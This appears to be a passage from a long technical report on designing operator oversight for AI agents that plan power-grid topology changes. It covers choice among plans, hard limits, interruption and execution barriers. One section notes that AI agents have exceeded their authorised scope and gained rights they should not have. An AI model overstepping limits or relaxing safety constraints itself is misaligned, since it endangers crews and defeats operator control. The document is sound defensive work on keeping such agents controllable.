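GridOptions, the tool in TenneT's control room, offers operators a varied set of plans without marking one as best. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, which covers nine substations in a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid where developers want to connect many new solar parks. The tool is meant to relieve congestion by changing the grid's topology, which would reduce the cost of redispatch and make room for maintenance.

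The tool works in the day-ahead and intraday timeframes. Each evening, operators check whether the grid would be secure under the conditions forecast for the next day, and they can wait about an hour for suggestions. Choosing carefully is far easier then than during an overload, when they may have only ten minutes to act.

GridOptions first calculates the line loads for all the permitted layouts in every hour and keeps a selection of layouts that stay within the limits for long stretches. It then finds the sequence of layouts through the day with the lowest total penalty, where each step from one hour to the next adds a penalty that depends on loading and switching. The penalty is a weighted sum, much like the score above, but the tool draws many random sets of weights and solves the problem again for each. It therefore also keeps plans that are best only when switching is weighted heavily.

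This still produces far more plans than anyone could read, and picking those with the best scores would bring back the near-copies. GridOptions therefore uses a form of quality-diversity optimisation, which keeps the best plans of each kind instead of the best overall. It groups plans by the substations they switch. From each group it takes the best plan on each objective, the best on average and a few that change the layout least often. There are usually four or five groups, which gives about 20 to 30 plans a day.

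Grouping by substation matters because plans with identical scores are not always interchangeable. If a crew is working at one substation, the operator needs a plan that achieves the same result at another substation.

GridOptions recalculates the selected plans in the commercial simulation program that the operators already use and shows them in a table. For each plan and hour, operators see the highest line load with everything in service, the highest line load after a single failure, the number of substations to switch and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark values above warning thresholds. Operators can sort and filter the plans, or open one to see detailed loads and switch positions.

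### What use at TenneT has shown

Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often reduced the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 percent, and that the tool's plans were significantly better than those operators often considered. In one example, switching two substations in the morning removed overloads that would otherwise have lasted for hours. These results don't show whether operators chose well among the plans.

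TenneT started with a fixed shortlist of plans, because a new set of varied plans every day took too long to calculate and risked overwhelming the operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it. The tool recalculates the effects of the shortlisted plans for each new day. The developers revise the list less often, for example once a month, after going through new plans with the operators.

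With a fixed list, operators lose some of the benefit of the search but choose among plans they already know. That seems worthwhile, especially if TenneT later brings the tool closer to real time, when nobody would have time to study 20 new plans. The weakness is that on a day unlike any in the historical data the developers used, every plan on the list may be unsuitable, and operators will have grown used to finding the answer there.

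### Evidence in place of a verdict

Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions as an application of evaluative AI, an approach that Tim Miller proposed as an alternative to recommendations. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) introduces the approach with two hypothetical friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against that idea and any alternative you raise, but never gives an answer.

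Most AI decision aids work like Bluster. Miller argues that adding an explanation doesn't change this, because the explanation usually consists of reasons for the recommended option and against the others. Someone who disagrees learns nothing about the merits of their own idea.

An evaluative tool may narrow down the options, but it then gives evidence for and against each remaining one, however likely the tool rates it. In Miller's medical example, the tool reduces seven possible diagnoses of a skin lesion to three. One of the three is a common skin cancer, and the tool lists the lesion's colour and position as evidence for it and the asymmetric shape and itchiness as evidence against it. For plan B above, the display could list the short time away from the reference state as a point for the plan and the margin of only 1 percent as a point against it.

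Miller argues, in part, that a recommendation divides people's effort between judging the problem and judging the machine. An operator advised to split the substation has to ask both whether this will relieve the line and whether the agent's reasoning is sound. Without a recommendation, the second question matters less, and the operator can concentrate on the grid.

Miller also draws on research into how experts decide, citing a study of trainee anaesthetists by Rudolph (2003). Trainees who fixed on one explanation did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best performers quickly formed a view and then looked for evidence against it. This supports the fourth design in particular, provided that the feedback includes evidence against the operator's view.

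As of 2025, GridOptions showed the strengths and weaknesses of only its own plans, not of a plan the operator had drafted.

### Objections to evaluative AI

Miller raises two objections to his own approach. The first is that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too. He replies that evaluative tools give people more control and follow the way they naturally reason, which is plausible but needs testing. The second is that the approach requires more mental effort, which he doubts designers can avoid.

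He therefore recommends it for decisions that are infrequent, have serious consequences and leave time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) names critical infrastructure as a suitable field, but also assumes that the decision maker has time. Operators have that time when they plan for the next day, but not when an overload will disconnect a line in four minutes.

A tool that leaves out the verdict still isn't neutral, because its developers decide which options it filters out and what it counts as evidence. If the tool doesn't calculate voltage, it will never show low voltage as an argument against a plan, however balanced the display looks.

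When Miller described the two friends to an audience, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. This is weak evidence of what people want from a tool they have to use every day, because agreeing that Prudence sounds wiser takes no effort.

### What experiments have found

There is little evidence so far, and most of it comes from people who are not operators. In *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), participants decided more accurately when they were shown evidence for and against each hypothesis than when they were given recommendations. They also relied less on the AI and were slightly more likely to disregard it when it could have helped.

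A later experiment found no gain in accuracy but a change in how people decided. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. The AI advice was right 70 percent of the time. One group had no AI. A second received only a recommendation, a third received a recommendation with an explanation, and a fourth received a recommendation with tools to explore other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but received no recommendation.

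Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, against 28.9 seconds for those with a plain recommendation. The researchers also measured how much evidence people wanted before they accepted a theme:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)].$$

Here $H$ is the share of real themes that people accepted, $F$ is the share of false ones they accepted, and $Z$ converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A lower $c$ means that people accept on weaker evidence. At baseline, $c$ was 1.16, which is very cautious. A plain recommendation lowered it by 0.19, and one with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation did not change it significantly.

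If people can tell real themes from false ones moderately well (a separation of one standard deviation), lowering $c$ from 1.16 to 0.82 would raise the share of false themes they accept from about 5 to 9 percent, and the share of real ones from 25 to 37 percent. This may even be an improvement in a word puzzle, but the same shift would be worrying in a control room, where accepting a bad plan can do far more harm than refusing a good one.

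The group most relevant to designers had both a recommendation and tools to explore alternatives, and its threshold still fell by 0.21. If this holds for operators, adding alternatives below a highlighted plan won't undo the effect of the highlight. Benk and Miller also conclude that expertise gives no protection against this effect, but they base this on differences in knowledge among lay participants, so it may not apply to professionals.

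Another way to protect people's judgement is to make them decide before they see the advice. Miller describes experiments by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) that tested this and two other ways of making people think first. Together, the three measures slightly reduced the tendency to follow wrong advice but did not significantly improve performance, and participants liked them least of all the designs. Operators might benefit more than those participants did, because deciding first would also give them regular practice. But a company that introduces it should expect complaints and should probably reserve it for decisions that can wait.

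*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested time-critical medical decisions, which are closer to a control-room emergency. Participants worked with no AI support, with information compiled by an AI, or with that information plus a recommendation, which appeared only after they had heard the case. They ranked both kinds of support as more effective than none. Several said they reconsidered when a recommendation contradicted their first decision. In three instances, the countdown ended before a participant who was given a recommendation had decided, and two of those three recommendations were correct.

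Showing the facts first and the recommendation later may suit urgent grid problems better than leaving the recommendation out. The operator would see the overload and the time remaining, perhaps indicate a preferred region or type of action with one click, and then see the plans.

### Advice in the operator's own style

An agent could also learn how each operator tends to solve problems and propose plans in that style. Air traffic control is a good place to try this because several manoeuvres can often keep the same two aircraft apart. Leyli-abadi and colleagues cite work by Westin, Hilburn and others (2020) on such personalised support among the tools meant to reduce controllers' workload.

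Matching plans to an operator's style could help when two plans are equally good, because the operator would understand the familiar one faster. But if operators accepted more plans, that wouldn't prove that their decisions had improved. An operator may check a plan less carefully if it looks like their own idea, and an agent that copies an operator's habits will copy the bad ones too. A fair test would therefore include faulty plans in both the operator's style and an unfamiliar one, and compare how many of each the operator catches.

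Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest "mirroring", in which the system shows people patterns in their own decisions to make them aware of their biases. An operator might learn, for example, that they chose redispatch nine of the last ten times a cheaper topology change would have worked. This seems more useful for oversight than using knowledge of an operator's habits to give advice that is easy to agree with.

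### When the neighbours are choosing too

The best plan for one network company can cause problems for its neighbour. Suppose two neighbouring companies each see 30 megawatts of spare capacity on a line that connects them, and each company's operator picks a plan that sends another 20 megawatts across it in the same direction. Each plan passes every test its operator runs, but together they exceed the spare capacity by 10 megawatts.

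A simulation from RAND, an American research organisation, gives some reason to think that AI could make such problems worse. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) models an electricity system in which power producers choose how much to generate, and firms representing groups of consumers choose how much to use. Players with AI could consider every possible action, while the others could consider only small changes to their current action. The researchers varied the number of AI users and ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 rounds.

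The system performed best while AI users were a minority. As their number grew, more runs fell to a much worse level and stayed there. The players' choices were partly random, so everyone occasionally made a poor one. Players without AI could make only small mistakes, which the next player could correct, but players with AI could make large ones, and later players often had no action big enough to compensate.

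Three other advantages of AI (faster decisions, more reliable communication and picking the best option more consistently) did not cause this decline. When the researchers also restricted AI users to small changes, the system stabilized at about −970,000 on the paper's scale of overall benefit. That was much worse than the roughly −15,000 reached with few unrestricted AI users, but far better than the −4.5 million of the bad outcome.

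The working paper is weak evidence about how a real grid would behave. Its model can't represent an overloaded line, and the researchers could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier model they built on. The paper has not been formally peer reviewed. In the model, players without AI differ only in having fewer options. It doesn't simulate control rooms or confusion, although a popular account by RAND describes the players as grid operators and says those without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves.

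The mechanism, in which players make large moves one after another without coordination, may carry over. Tapia and colleagues suggest that a central authority might repair the damage if it could get several players to change course at the same time. They did not test advance notice between neighbours, but the same reasoning supports it, since a company that knows about a large change beforehand can adjust its own plans or object.

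The agent should mark every plan that would noticeably change the flows in a neighbouring network. For a day-ahead plan, the neighbour can receive the size, start and duration of the change before the operator approves the plan, and can simulate the change together with its own plans. In an emergency there may be no time for this, so the operator needs to see which plans affect only the company's own grid.

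### "None of these"

Under any design, all of the agent's plans may be wrong for the situation, so the operator needs a "none of these" button as prominent as the button for accepting a plan. If refusing takes four clicks and a written justification while accepting takes one click, tired operators will accept plans they doubt.

Rejecting every plan is different from deciding to do nothing. The agent can calculate the consequences of leaving the grid as it is, so doing nothing should be listed as an option, with the resulting loads and risks. An operator who chooses "None of these" will solve the problem another way, perhaps with their own plan or by changing the limits and asking the agent to search again.

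A rejection also differs from silence. In the medical experiment, some participants ran out of time, so we can't tell whether they disagreed with the advice or were still thinking. A control room's log should record rejections and silence separately because they call for different remedies. Frequent rejections suggest that the agent's plans are poor or that it lacks information, while frequent silence suggests that it asks too late or that the operators have too much to do.

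Letting operators choose their reason for refusing from a short list, such as "crew on site", "too little margin" or "don't understand the plan", makes the record more useful without taking much time. Developers can use the record to find out what is missing from the agent's shortlist. After an accident, it can also show that an operator who was offered three bad plans refused them all.

### Requirements for choice

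The company decides how many plans its operators can handle, and how large an effect on a neighbour has to be before it counts.

1. When time allows, the agent shall offer several plans that differ in the substations or the type of remedial action they use, with none highlighted or selected in advance. The tester changes the order of the plans and checks whether the operators' choices follow the position on the screen.

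2. The display shall show each objective separately. If it also shows a combined score, the operator shall be able to see and change the weights. The tester looks for cases in which a small change in the weights produces a different winner.

3. The agent shall separate plans that break a security limit from those that don't, and shall show the consequences of doing nothing. The tester uses a day on which the reference state is overloaded.

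4. The operator shall be able to enter a plan and receive the same evidence for and against it as for the agent's own plans. The tester enters one of the agent's plans as if it came from the operator and compares the two assessments.

5. In urgent situations, the agent shall put plans that the operators have already studied first and mark any that are new to them. The tester measures how long operators need to explain a new plan correctly, and compares this with the time they would have.

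6. Every plan with a noticeable effect on a neighbouring network shall carry a warning, and the neighbour shall receive notice before the plan starts, where time permits. The tester prepares two plans that are safe separately but not together.

7. "None of these" shall take no more steps than accepting a plan, and the log shall distinguish it from a decision to do nothing and from no answer. The tester gives each of the three responses in turn, and checks the log and whether any plan went ahead.

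## How can the operator limit what the agent proposes?

An operator who knows that a crew is working in a substation until 4 p.m. can enter a ban on switching there, and the agent must then plan around it. Other limits come from the network company, the law or the equipment.

### Who sets which limit

| Kind of limit | Example | Who sets it | Who may change it during a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical and legal | A line's thermal limit, or N-1 security | Engineers and lawmakers, before the agent goes into service | Nobody in the control room |
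| Standing rule | No more than three busbar couplers open at once | The network company | A supervisor, under a written procedure |
| Limit for this shift | No switching in this substation, or keep this power plant running | The operator | The operator |

Operators should be able to tighten limits set at a higher level of authority but not loosen them. For example, an operator who distrusts the forecast could cap a line at 90 percent of its thermal limit but could not raise the cap to 110 percent.

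A limit set for the shift also needs an exact scope. "Do not touch this substation" could mean only that no switch there may be operated, or also that no plan may greatly change the power flowing through it. Before the limit takes effect, the screen should list what the limit blocks, especially if the operator typed it in ordinary language and a language model interpreted it.

Operators may forget to remove a limit, which then blocks good plans for weeks. An automatic end time prevents this, but if the crew is running late, the limit will end while they are still at work, which is worse. At the end time, the system should therefore ask whether the crew has left, and keep the limit until somebody answers.

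### Asking operators what they would refuse

Standing rules are hard to write down because many exist only as operators' experience. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) collected such rules in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids* by showing operators proposed topologies and asking, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" The researchers work at TenneT, the research centre Forschungszentrum Jülich and Elia Group, which runs transmission grids in Belgium and Germany. They presented the study at CIGRE, an international association of power-grid engineers.

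They turned the answers into constraints that software can apply. A plan must not relieve one line by congesting another, and it should use few switching actions. It must keep voltages and voltage angles within safe bounds. The voltage angle measures how far apart in their cycle the voltages at two points are, and closing a breaker between the points when the angle is large can damage equipment. The plan must also be coordinated with neighbouring grids.

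Operators can probably say what is wrong with a particular plan more easily than they can list every rule they follow. However, asking them to critique example plans reveals only their objections to those examples, so it may miss a rule that matters once in ten years.

Some rules are also hard to express in a form an optimiser can use. *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids* (Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 constraints on topology changes, only four of which an optimiser of the kind used in Germany can take into account directly. These are current and voltage limits in the company's own grid, the same limits in neighbouring and lower-voltage grids, keeping the grid connected, and planned outages of equipment. The operator has to check the other ten some other way, and they include short-circuit currents, the order of switching, wear on equipment and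 whether staff are available.

### Before, during or after the search

An agent can apply a limit at three points. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes a program that uses all three to search for next-day topology changes. Planners at two European network companies are testing it. The program uses evolutionary search rather than a trained policy, but a learning agent can apply limits at the same points.

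Before the search, the program removes actions that are never allowed. These include substation arrangements that the switches cannot produce and any that would cut off part of the grid, either immediately or after a single failure. On the larger of two real grids, this leaves 168,596 substation arrangements and 318 lines that a plan may disconnect. The program also limits each plan to three split substations and two disconnected lines.

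When an operator bans switching in a substation, the agent removes that substation's switching actions from its list of options before it makes a plan. If the agent uses a trained policy, it sets the probability of those actions to zero instead. Either way, no plan can include them, however useful they would be.

Removing actions from the agent's options works only for limits that the agent can check from the action alone. Whether an action overloads a line depends on the rest of the plan. On the larger grid, the plans that worked combined actions that would each have made the congestion worse on their own. A filter that removed every such action would have ruled out those plans.

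The program therefore has to check limits on a plan's results after the search. It runs a full power-flow calculation on promising candidates and rejects those that fail. On the smaller grid, only 16.9 percent passed. About a quarter failed because they increased the overload or the number of overloaded lines, although the simplified calculation used in the search had shown an improvement. At that pass rate, an agent that submitted ten plans would have fewer than two left on average, so it needs to generate many more candidates than it shows.

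During the search, the program adds penalty points to a plan's score for each undesirable effect and looks for the plan with the lowest total. The penalties direct the search towards acceptable plans, so the program has fewer to reject later, but they don't guarantee that the plan with the lowest score respects the limit.

### When a penalty gives way

Suppose the agent scores each plan by the megawatts of overload it leaves and adds a penalty of 200 if the plan involves switching in the substation where the crew is working. The table compares the best plan of each type on two invented days.

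| Day | Plan | Overload left (MW) | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Avoids the substation | 250 | 0 | **250** |
| Quiet | Switches there | 150 | 200 | 350 |
| Stressed | Avoids the substation | 900 | 0 | **900** |
| Stressed | Switches there | 500 | 200 | 700 |

On the quiet day, the agent leaves the crew's substation alone. On the stressed day, it recommends switching there because 700 is less than 900. In general, if $C$ is the overload and $w$ the penalty, the agent breaks the limit whenever

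$$C_{\text{avoid}} - C_{\text{switch}} > w.$$

The penalty therefore fails when the grid is in trouble and the operator has the least time to notice. With a hard limit, the agent considers only plans that avoid the substation, regardless of any benefit elsewhere from using it.

A penalty of a million would give the same result in this example. But if every available plan breaks the limit, an agent that uses penalties still returns the plan with the lowest total, and that plan looks like any other recommendation. An agent with a hard limit returns nothing, so the operator finds out there is a problem.

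Westerbeck and colleagues use a penalty of 200 for each line or transformer that would be overloaded even with everything in service. On the smaller grid, their best plan reduced the overload after single failures from 2,637 to 905 megawatts, and a gain of that size outweighs the penalty for one such overload more than eight times over. They deliberately treat line limits as soft because redispatch follows and has to remove any remaining overload. That is reasonable in day-ahead planning, but when an operator approves a plan for immediate execution, there is no later stage to remove the overload.

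Penalties suit preferences that the company can price. Gardner and colleagues, for example, set the penalty for curtailing renewable energy above its actual cost, so their optimiser curtails a wind farm only when the alternatives are considerably worse. A penalty is unsuitable for switching next to a repair crew, because the crew's safety should not be traded against money.

Hard limits must also hold while a plan is being carried out. *Optimal Topology Transition* (2022) proposes applying normal operating limits to the main stages between the old layout and the new one, and looser emergency limits to the much shorter states between those stages. A ban that protects people should apply in full throughout the plan.

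### When the limits leave no plan

Operators may lose very little by strictly limiting how many changes the agent can propose. On a 118-node test grid, Han and colleagues report that switching off 42 lines reduced generation costs by 18.68 percent, while switching off only five reduced them by 13 percent. A cap of five would therefore keep about 70 percent of the saving. On the smaller of the real grids, a plan that split no substations left 918 megawatts of overload, only 13 more than the best plan, and that difference barely exceeds typical forecast errors.

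Limiting the agent to one action can leave the operator with no plan. On the larger grid, which started with 1,269 megawatts of overload, no plan with a single switching action passed the checks. Splitting two substations reduced the overload to 163 megawatts.

If the agent finds no solution within the operator's limits, it should identify which limits prevent one and calculate what would happen without them. For example, it could report, "No plan with one switching action reduces the overload. Two substation splits would reduce it from 1,269 to 163 megawatts." The agent should also report whether it searched only a shortlist of the permitted actions.

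Finding out which limit blocks a solution takes extra searches. If 12 limits are in force, the agent can test each one by dropping it and searching again, which takes 12 searches. If two limits block the solution together, it may have to try all 66 pairs. When time is short, the agent should start with the limits that the operator has the authority to change and leave out the physical ones, because the operator can't use a plan that would burn through a line.

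The agent must never relax a limit itself, but the operator may. If the limit protects a crew, the system should first require confirmation that the crew is clear. Otherwise, an operator with four minutes left may see only that pressing a button would greatly reduce the overload, and overlook the danger to the crew.

### Editing a plan and optimising again

An operator may object to only one part of a plan. Gardner and colleagues of RWTH Aachen University presented a prototype for such cases at the EnInnov 2026 energy conference. The operator can confirm a topology change, alter it, forbid it or add another, and have the system optimise again. For each hour of the day, the operator can fix the layout, allow a selection of layouts or leave the choice open. The software reuses most of its earlier calculations, which makes several rounds of revision practical.

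The researchers tested the prototype on 12 hours of a December day, using a 120-node model of the German grid as it might look in 2037. Allowing topology changes improved the optimiser's objective by 47.3 percent compared with using only other remedial actions. But the resulting schedule contained 76 topology changes, which the researchers did not expect operators to accept.

For the last seven hours, the schedule alternated between two layouts. The researchers tested each layout for the whole period, and the objective worsened by at most 0.5 percent. They kept the better one and extended it to the hour before. They also simplified the schedule for the early hours, partly by giving one substation the arrangement it had in the other layouts. The resulting schedule had 10 topology changes, 86.8 percent fewer than the original, and its objective was 0.2 percent worse.

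The optimiser could not have found the final schedule by itself, because the schedule included a layout that the software had not selected in advance. Editing can therefore add to the agent's options as well as restrict them.

The case study covers one 12-hour period, and the paper reports no trial with control-room staff, so it doesn't show whether operators would find such improvements during a shift. The prototype also can't yet display the power flows that would follow the worst single failure. An operator who rearranges a substation by hand needs that information at least as much as one who accepts the agent's proposed arrangement.

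Editing one hour can affect others. In the case study, costs fell sharply in an hour whose layout had stayed the same, because power plants can change their output only gradually and the schedule for the surrounding hours was different. After each edit, the display should therefore show the effect on the whole period.

Operators could also rank the agent's plans and let the software revise them. In *Addressing Model Inaccuracies in Transmission Network Reconfiguration via Diverse Alternatives*, Bannmüller, Cunat and colleagues (2025) generated 100 plans that cost at most 5 percent more than the cheapest one. They ranked these plans using formulas in place of an operator's judgement, then used the top ten to steer the search for another 100. The second set was better on some criteria, such as the total load on the lines, but the method did not help operators who want to stay close to the familiar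 layout. Operators do care about that, so a hard cap on the number of changes would serve them better than a ranking that may have no effect.

### Learning from refusals

Operators' refusals could also change the agent permanently if developers train it on them. This is appealing because every shift produces new examples at no extra cost, and operators have information the agent lacks.

*Investigating Network Topology Optimization in the German Transmission Grid* (Preuschoff, Fester and colleagues, 2024) used real planning data and found that an optimiser could in theory improve its objective by 50.7 percent. The topology changes that German planners had already scheduled achieved about 70 percent of that improvement with far less effort to carry out, which gives an idea of how much operators know. Requiring each layout to last for a minimum time made the optimiser's suggestions more practical,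 but they then performed worse than the planners' measures.

An agent trained to propose what operators usually accept would learn much of this knowledge, but the training would do little to reward it for finding the remaining 30 percent. Some of that may be unattainable for good reasons, and operators may have missed the rest out of habit.

A refusal alone doesn't show why the operator rejected the plan. Suppose operators refuse 40 plans that split a certain substation. In 25 cases a crew was working there, in ten the operator didn't recognise the layout, and in five the voltage would have been too low. Only the last five refusals reflect a lasting property of the grid. An agent trained on the refusals without the reasons would learn to avoid the substation altogether, even after the crew had left.

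The mistake would then be hard to discover because the agent would stop proposing the split, so operators could not accept it and no new data would contradict the old. Meanwhile, operators would accept a larger share of the agent's plans, which the company could easily mistake for an improvement in the agent.

Using operators' approvals as training data is no safer. If operators approve wrong plans as readily as Skitka's students followed wrong instructions, the agent will be trained on its own errors, labeled as correct.

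The CIGRE study suggests a better use for refusals, in which developers and operators review the reasons together, simulate the refused plans and write a standing rule where the objection holds up. The company can read such a rule, test it and delete it if it is wrong, which is far harder with a preference learned by a neural network. A rule based on a temporary limit should expire when that limit is lifted.

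### What the agent can reach

These limits apply to the agent's plans, and they offer little protection if the agent can also operate breakers directly or edit the list of limits. Capable AI agents have sometimes exceeded their authorised scope despite written instructions. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), lists privilege escalation, in which software gains access rights it should not have, among the risks of such agents. The network company therefore needs technical barriers that work whatever the agent tries to do.

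CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance on connecting AI to operational technology, the computers and devices that control physical equipment. CISA wrote it with other American agencies and partners in six more countries. It recommends sending data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI needs no permanent connection into that network. In one example, a system that recommends maintenance can read the data but not change anything. The guidance also advises companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and says that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions.

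Read-only access suits an agent that only gives advice. If approved plans are to be carried out automatically, the company can use a separate program to execute them. The agent places its plan in a queue, and the operator approves it with a personal login. Only the execution program holds the credentials for the breakers, and it checks the approval and the current limits before it sends any command, so an error in the agent can't switch a line by itself.

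The agent should never use the operator's login. CISA asks for logs that record the AI under an identity separate from those of users and other machines. Otherwise, investigators might be unable to tell whether a person or the agent had changed a limit.

The execution program should also check every command, including those from inside the company's network. This follows the "zero trust" approach, which assumes that an attacker may already be inside. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* reports that the US National Security Agency now recommends this approach for operational technology, mainly in defence, but warns that older equipment may not support the necessary controls. If a substation device can't verify who sent a command, another device in front of it needs to do so.

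Companies can also widen an agent's powers gradually. Edwards (2026) reports in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* that CISA and its partners advise organisations to introduce such agents in stages. A grid agent could first give read-only advice, then be allowed to submit plans for execution, starting with a few substations.

### Requirements for limits

The company decides which limits are hard and who may change them.

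1. Before a limit for the shift takes effect, the system shall list the equipment and actions it blocks. The tester enters an ambiguous limit and checks whether the operator can see how the system has interpreted it.

2. No plan shall break a hard limit at any step, whatever the benefit. The tester creates a case in which breaking the limit would remove every overload, and another in which only an intermediate step breaks it.

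3. If no plan satisfies the limits, the agent shall report this, name the limits responsible and show what relaxing them would achieve, without relaxing any itself. The tester sets two limits that block every plan only in combination.

4. A limit that protects people shall stay in force until an authorised person removes it. The tester lets its end time pass without an answer, restarts the software and simulates a change of shift.

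5. A plan that the operator has edited shall pass the same checks as one from the agent. The tester edits a safe plan so that it no longer survives the loss of a line.

6. The agent's credentials shall not allow it to operate equipment or change a limit. The tester uses them to attempt both, and checks that the attempts fail and appear in the log under the agent's identity.

7. The execution program shall check the limits again immediately before the first command. The tester adds a limit after the operator has approved a plan that breaks it.

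8. Refusals shall not change the agent until the company has reviewed the reasons. The tester adds a series of refusals with a temporary cause, removes the cause, and checks whether the agent proposes the plan again.

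## How can the operator interrupt the agent, and what happens if nobody answers?

Operators may want to stop an agent because its messages distract them, because they disagree with a plan, because a plan under way is going wrong, or because they no longer trust the agent. A single stop button cannot handle all four cases, because each kind of stop leaves the agent and the network in a different state.

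### Four meanings of "stop"

| What the operator does | State of the network | State of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Silences the agent | Unchanged, with any problem still there | It keeps watching, shows that it is muted and starts nothing new |
| Refuses a plan | Unchanged, with the problem still there | It drops the plan, keeps the problem open and shows what else is possible |
| Halts a plan partly carried out | Somewhere between the old layout and the new one, which has to be secure | It sends no more commands, reports which steps took effect and waits |
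| Takes the agent out of service | As it stands, with no step half done | It can no longer submit plans, and a person or other software has taken over its tasks |

Silencing the agent is risky at the level of automation where plans go ahead unless somebody vetoes them. The veto period could end while the agent is muted, and the agent would then carry out a plan that nobody had seen. Muting must therefore suspend such plans. It should also end automatically after a few minutes, and it should never block a warning that a limit is about to be broken and no safe plan exists.

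If the operator refuses a plan, the agent should not offer it again within minutes unless something relevant has changed, and it should then state what changed.

To take the agent out of service, the operator has to halt any approved plan first, because the execution program may still hold commands from it, and then withdraw the agent's access. If the agent also did routine jobs, such as reconnecting lines after brief faults, somebody else has to take them over. The EU's AI Act mentions a "stop" button that brings a system to a halt in a safe state. Reaching a safe state is difficult for a power grid because electricity keeps flowing after the software stops.

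### The last time to decide

An operator can also lose control by waiting. Mussi and colleagues define the last time to decide as the deadline minus the action's lead time, which is how long the action needs to take effect:

$$t_{\text{last}} = t_{\text{deadline}} - t_{\text{lead}}.$$

In this invented case, an overloaded line will trip at minute 15 unless somebody relieves it.

| Remedial action | Lead time | Last time to decide |
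|---|---|---|
| Redispatch | 12 minutes | Minute 3 |
| Topology change | 4 minutes | Minute 11 |
| Disconnecting some customers | 1 minute | Minute 14 |

If the operator is on the telephone until minute 5, redispatch is no longer possible, even though nobody rejected it. After minute 11, the only remaining option is to disconnect customers. With a single countdown to minute 15, the operator could think at minute 5 that ten minutes remain for every option. The display therefore needs a separate countdown for each plan, and it should mark expired plans instead of removing them.

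The operator also needs time to check a plan before its countdown ends. If checking the redispatch takes two minutes, the agent has to present it by minute 1.

The operator also cannot try the topology change first and keep redispatch in reserve. Redispatch has to start by minute 3, but even if the switching starts at minute 0, the operator learns whether it worked only at minute 4. An operator who wants both remedies available has to start redispatch before knowing the result and cancel it if the switching works, which costs some money. A topology change that starts by minute 7 at least leaves time for another attempt.

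These times are estimates. If the redispatch sometimes takes 14 minutes, the safe limit is minute 1, and if demand rises, the line may trip before minute 15. The countdown should use cautious values and update as the measurements change. Some actions also have an earliest possible time, and Mussi and colleagues list cooldown times before switching among the things operators must know. A breaker that can't operate again until minute 12 can't be used for a topology change that has to start by minute 11.

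Waiting can still be the right decision. Marot and colleagues describe an operator who starts watching two areas of a grid at 7:00. A failure in one area might cause overloads at about 9:00, and three corrective actions are available. A failure in the other might come at 8:30, and only one preventive action is available. A new simulation at 8:00 shows that the problem forecast for 9:00 has disappeared, so acting on it at 7:00 would have been wasted effort. The display should offer a "decide later" button that records the choice and reminds the operator before the last time to decide. The record distinguishes an operator who is waiting for a better forecast from one who hasn't noticed the plan.

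### Why halting can be worse than finishing

Suppose three parallel lines each carry 40 megawatts and each have a limit of 100. An approved plan moves one of them to another busbar, which takes the line out of service for a minute while the switches move. During that minute, the other two carry 60 megawatts each. If one of them failed, the last would have to carry 120.

An operator who sees something odd and halts the plan at this point leaves the grid in its weakest state until somebody acts again. Finishing the move would have restored the third line within a minute. Redispatch has the same problem: if one plant has cut its output by 200 megawatts and the operator halts the plan before another plant increases its output, generation is 200 megawatts short of consumption.

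Every intermediate state of a plan should therefore satisfy the same security rules as the final one. Where this is impossible, the display must show the operator, before approval, which steps must run together. A halt command that arrives during such a group takes effect at the next safe point, and the button should show when that will be, for example "will stop after step 3, in 40 seconds". The main stages of a plan are the natural places to stop, and *Optimal Topology Transition* proposes normal operating limits for them.

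Some safe points are safe only for a limited time. For example, a line may be able to carry 120 percent of its normal limit for ten minutes, so a plan halted while the line is overloaded needs a new countdown.

The operator also needs a way to halt the agent immediately, whatever the state of the grid, because a crew may be standing beside equipment that the next command would energise. In that case, an overload is less dangerous than letting the agent continue. This immediate halt should be a separate control, with a warning about the state in which it would leave the grid.

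A plan can also halt because a breaker doesn't respond or a communication link fails. A plan that is safe only if every step succeeds is therefore a poor one, even if no operator ever interrupts it.

### Going back

In a simulation, undoing an action is easy because the software can restore a saved copy of the network. On a real grid, undoing an action means carrying out another plan from the grid's current conditions. Demand may have risen since, so the old layout would now be overloaded. The voltage angle across an open breaker may have grown too large to close it safely. A power plant that has shut down may need hours to restart, and restoring power to customers doesn't undo the interruption they had.

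Wear from reversing actions is a concern mainly when reversals are frequent. If an agent's trial and error added ten operations a day to a breaker built for 20,000 operations, the breaker would reach that number in about five and a half years.

Al-Refai and colleagues warn that agents which work in a loop can accumulate errors and take actions with irreversible effects. An agent that misread a measurement while carrying out a plan will probably misread it again when reversing the plan. Before the operator approves the plan, the system should therefore prepare a procedure for reversing the actions taken up to each safe point, and the execution program should be able to run that procedure without the agent. After a halt, the operator needs to compare the line loads and duration of three options (finishing the plan, staying in the current state and reversing the actions already taken). The system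 must recalculate these figures from current measurements, since a reversal that it checked ten minutes ago may no longer be safe.

### When nobody answers

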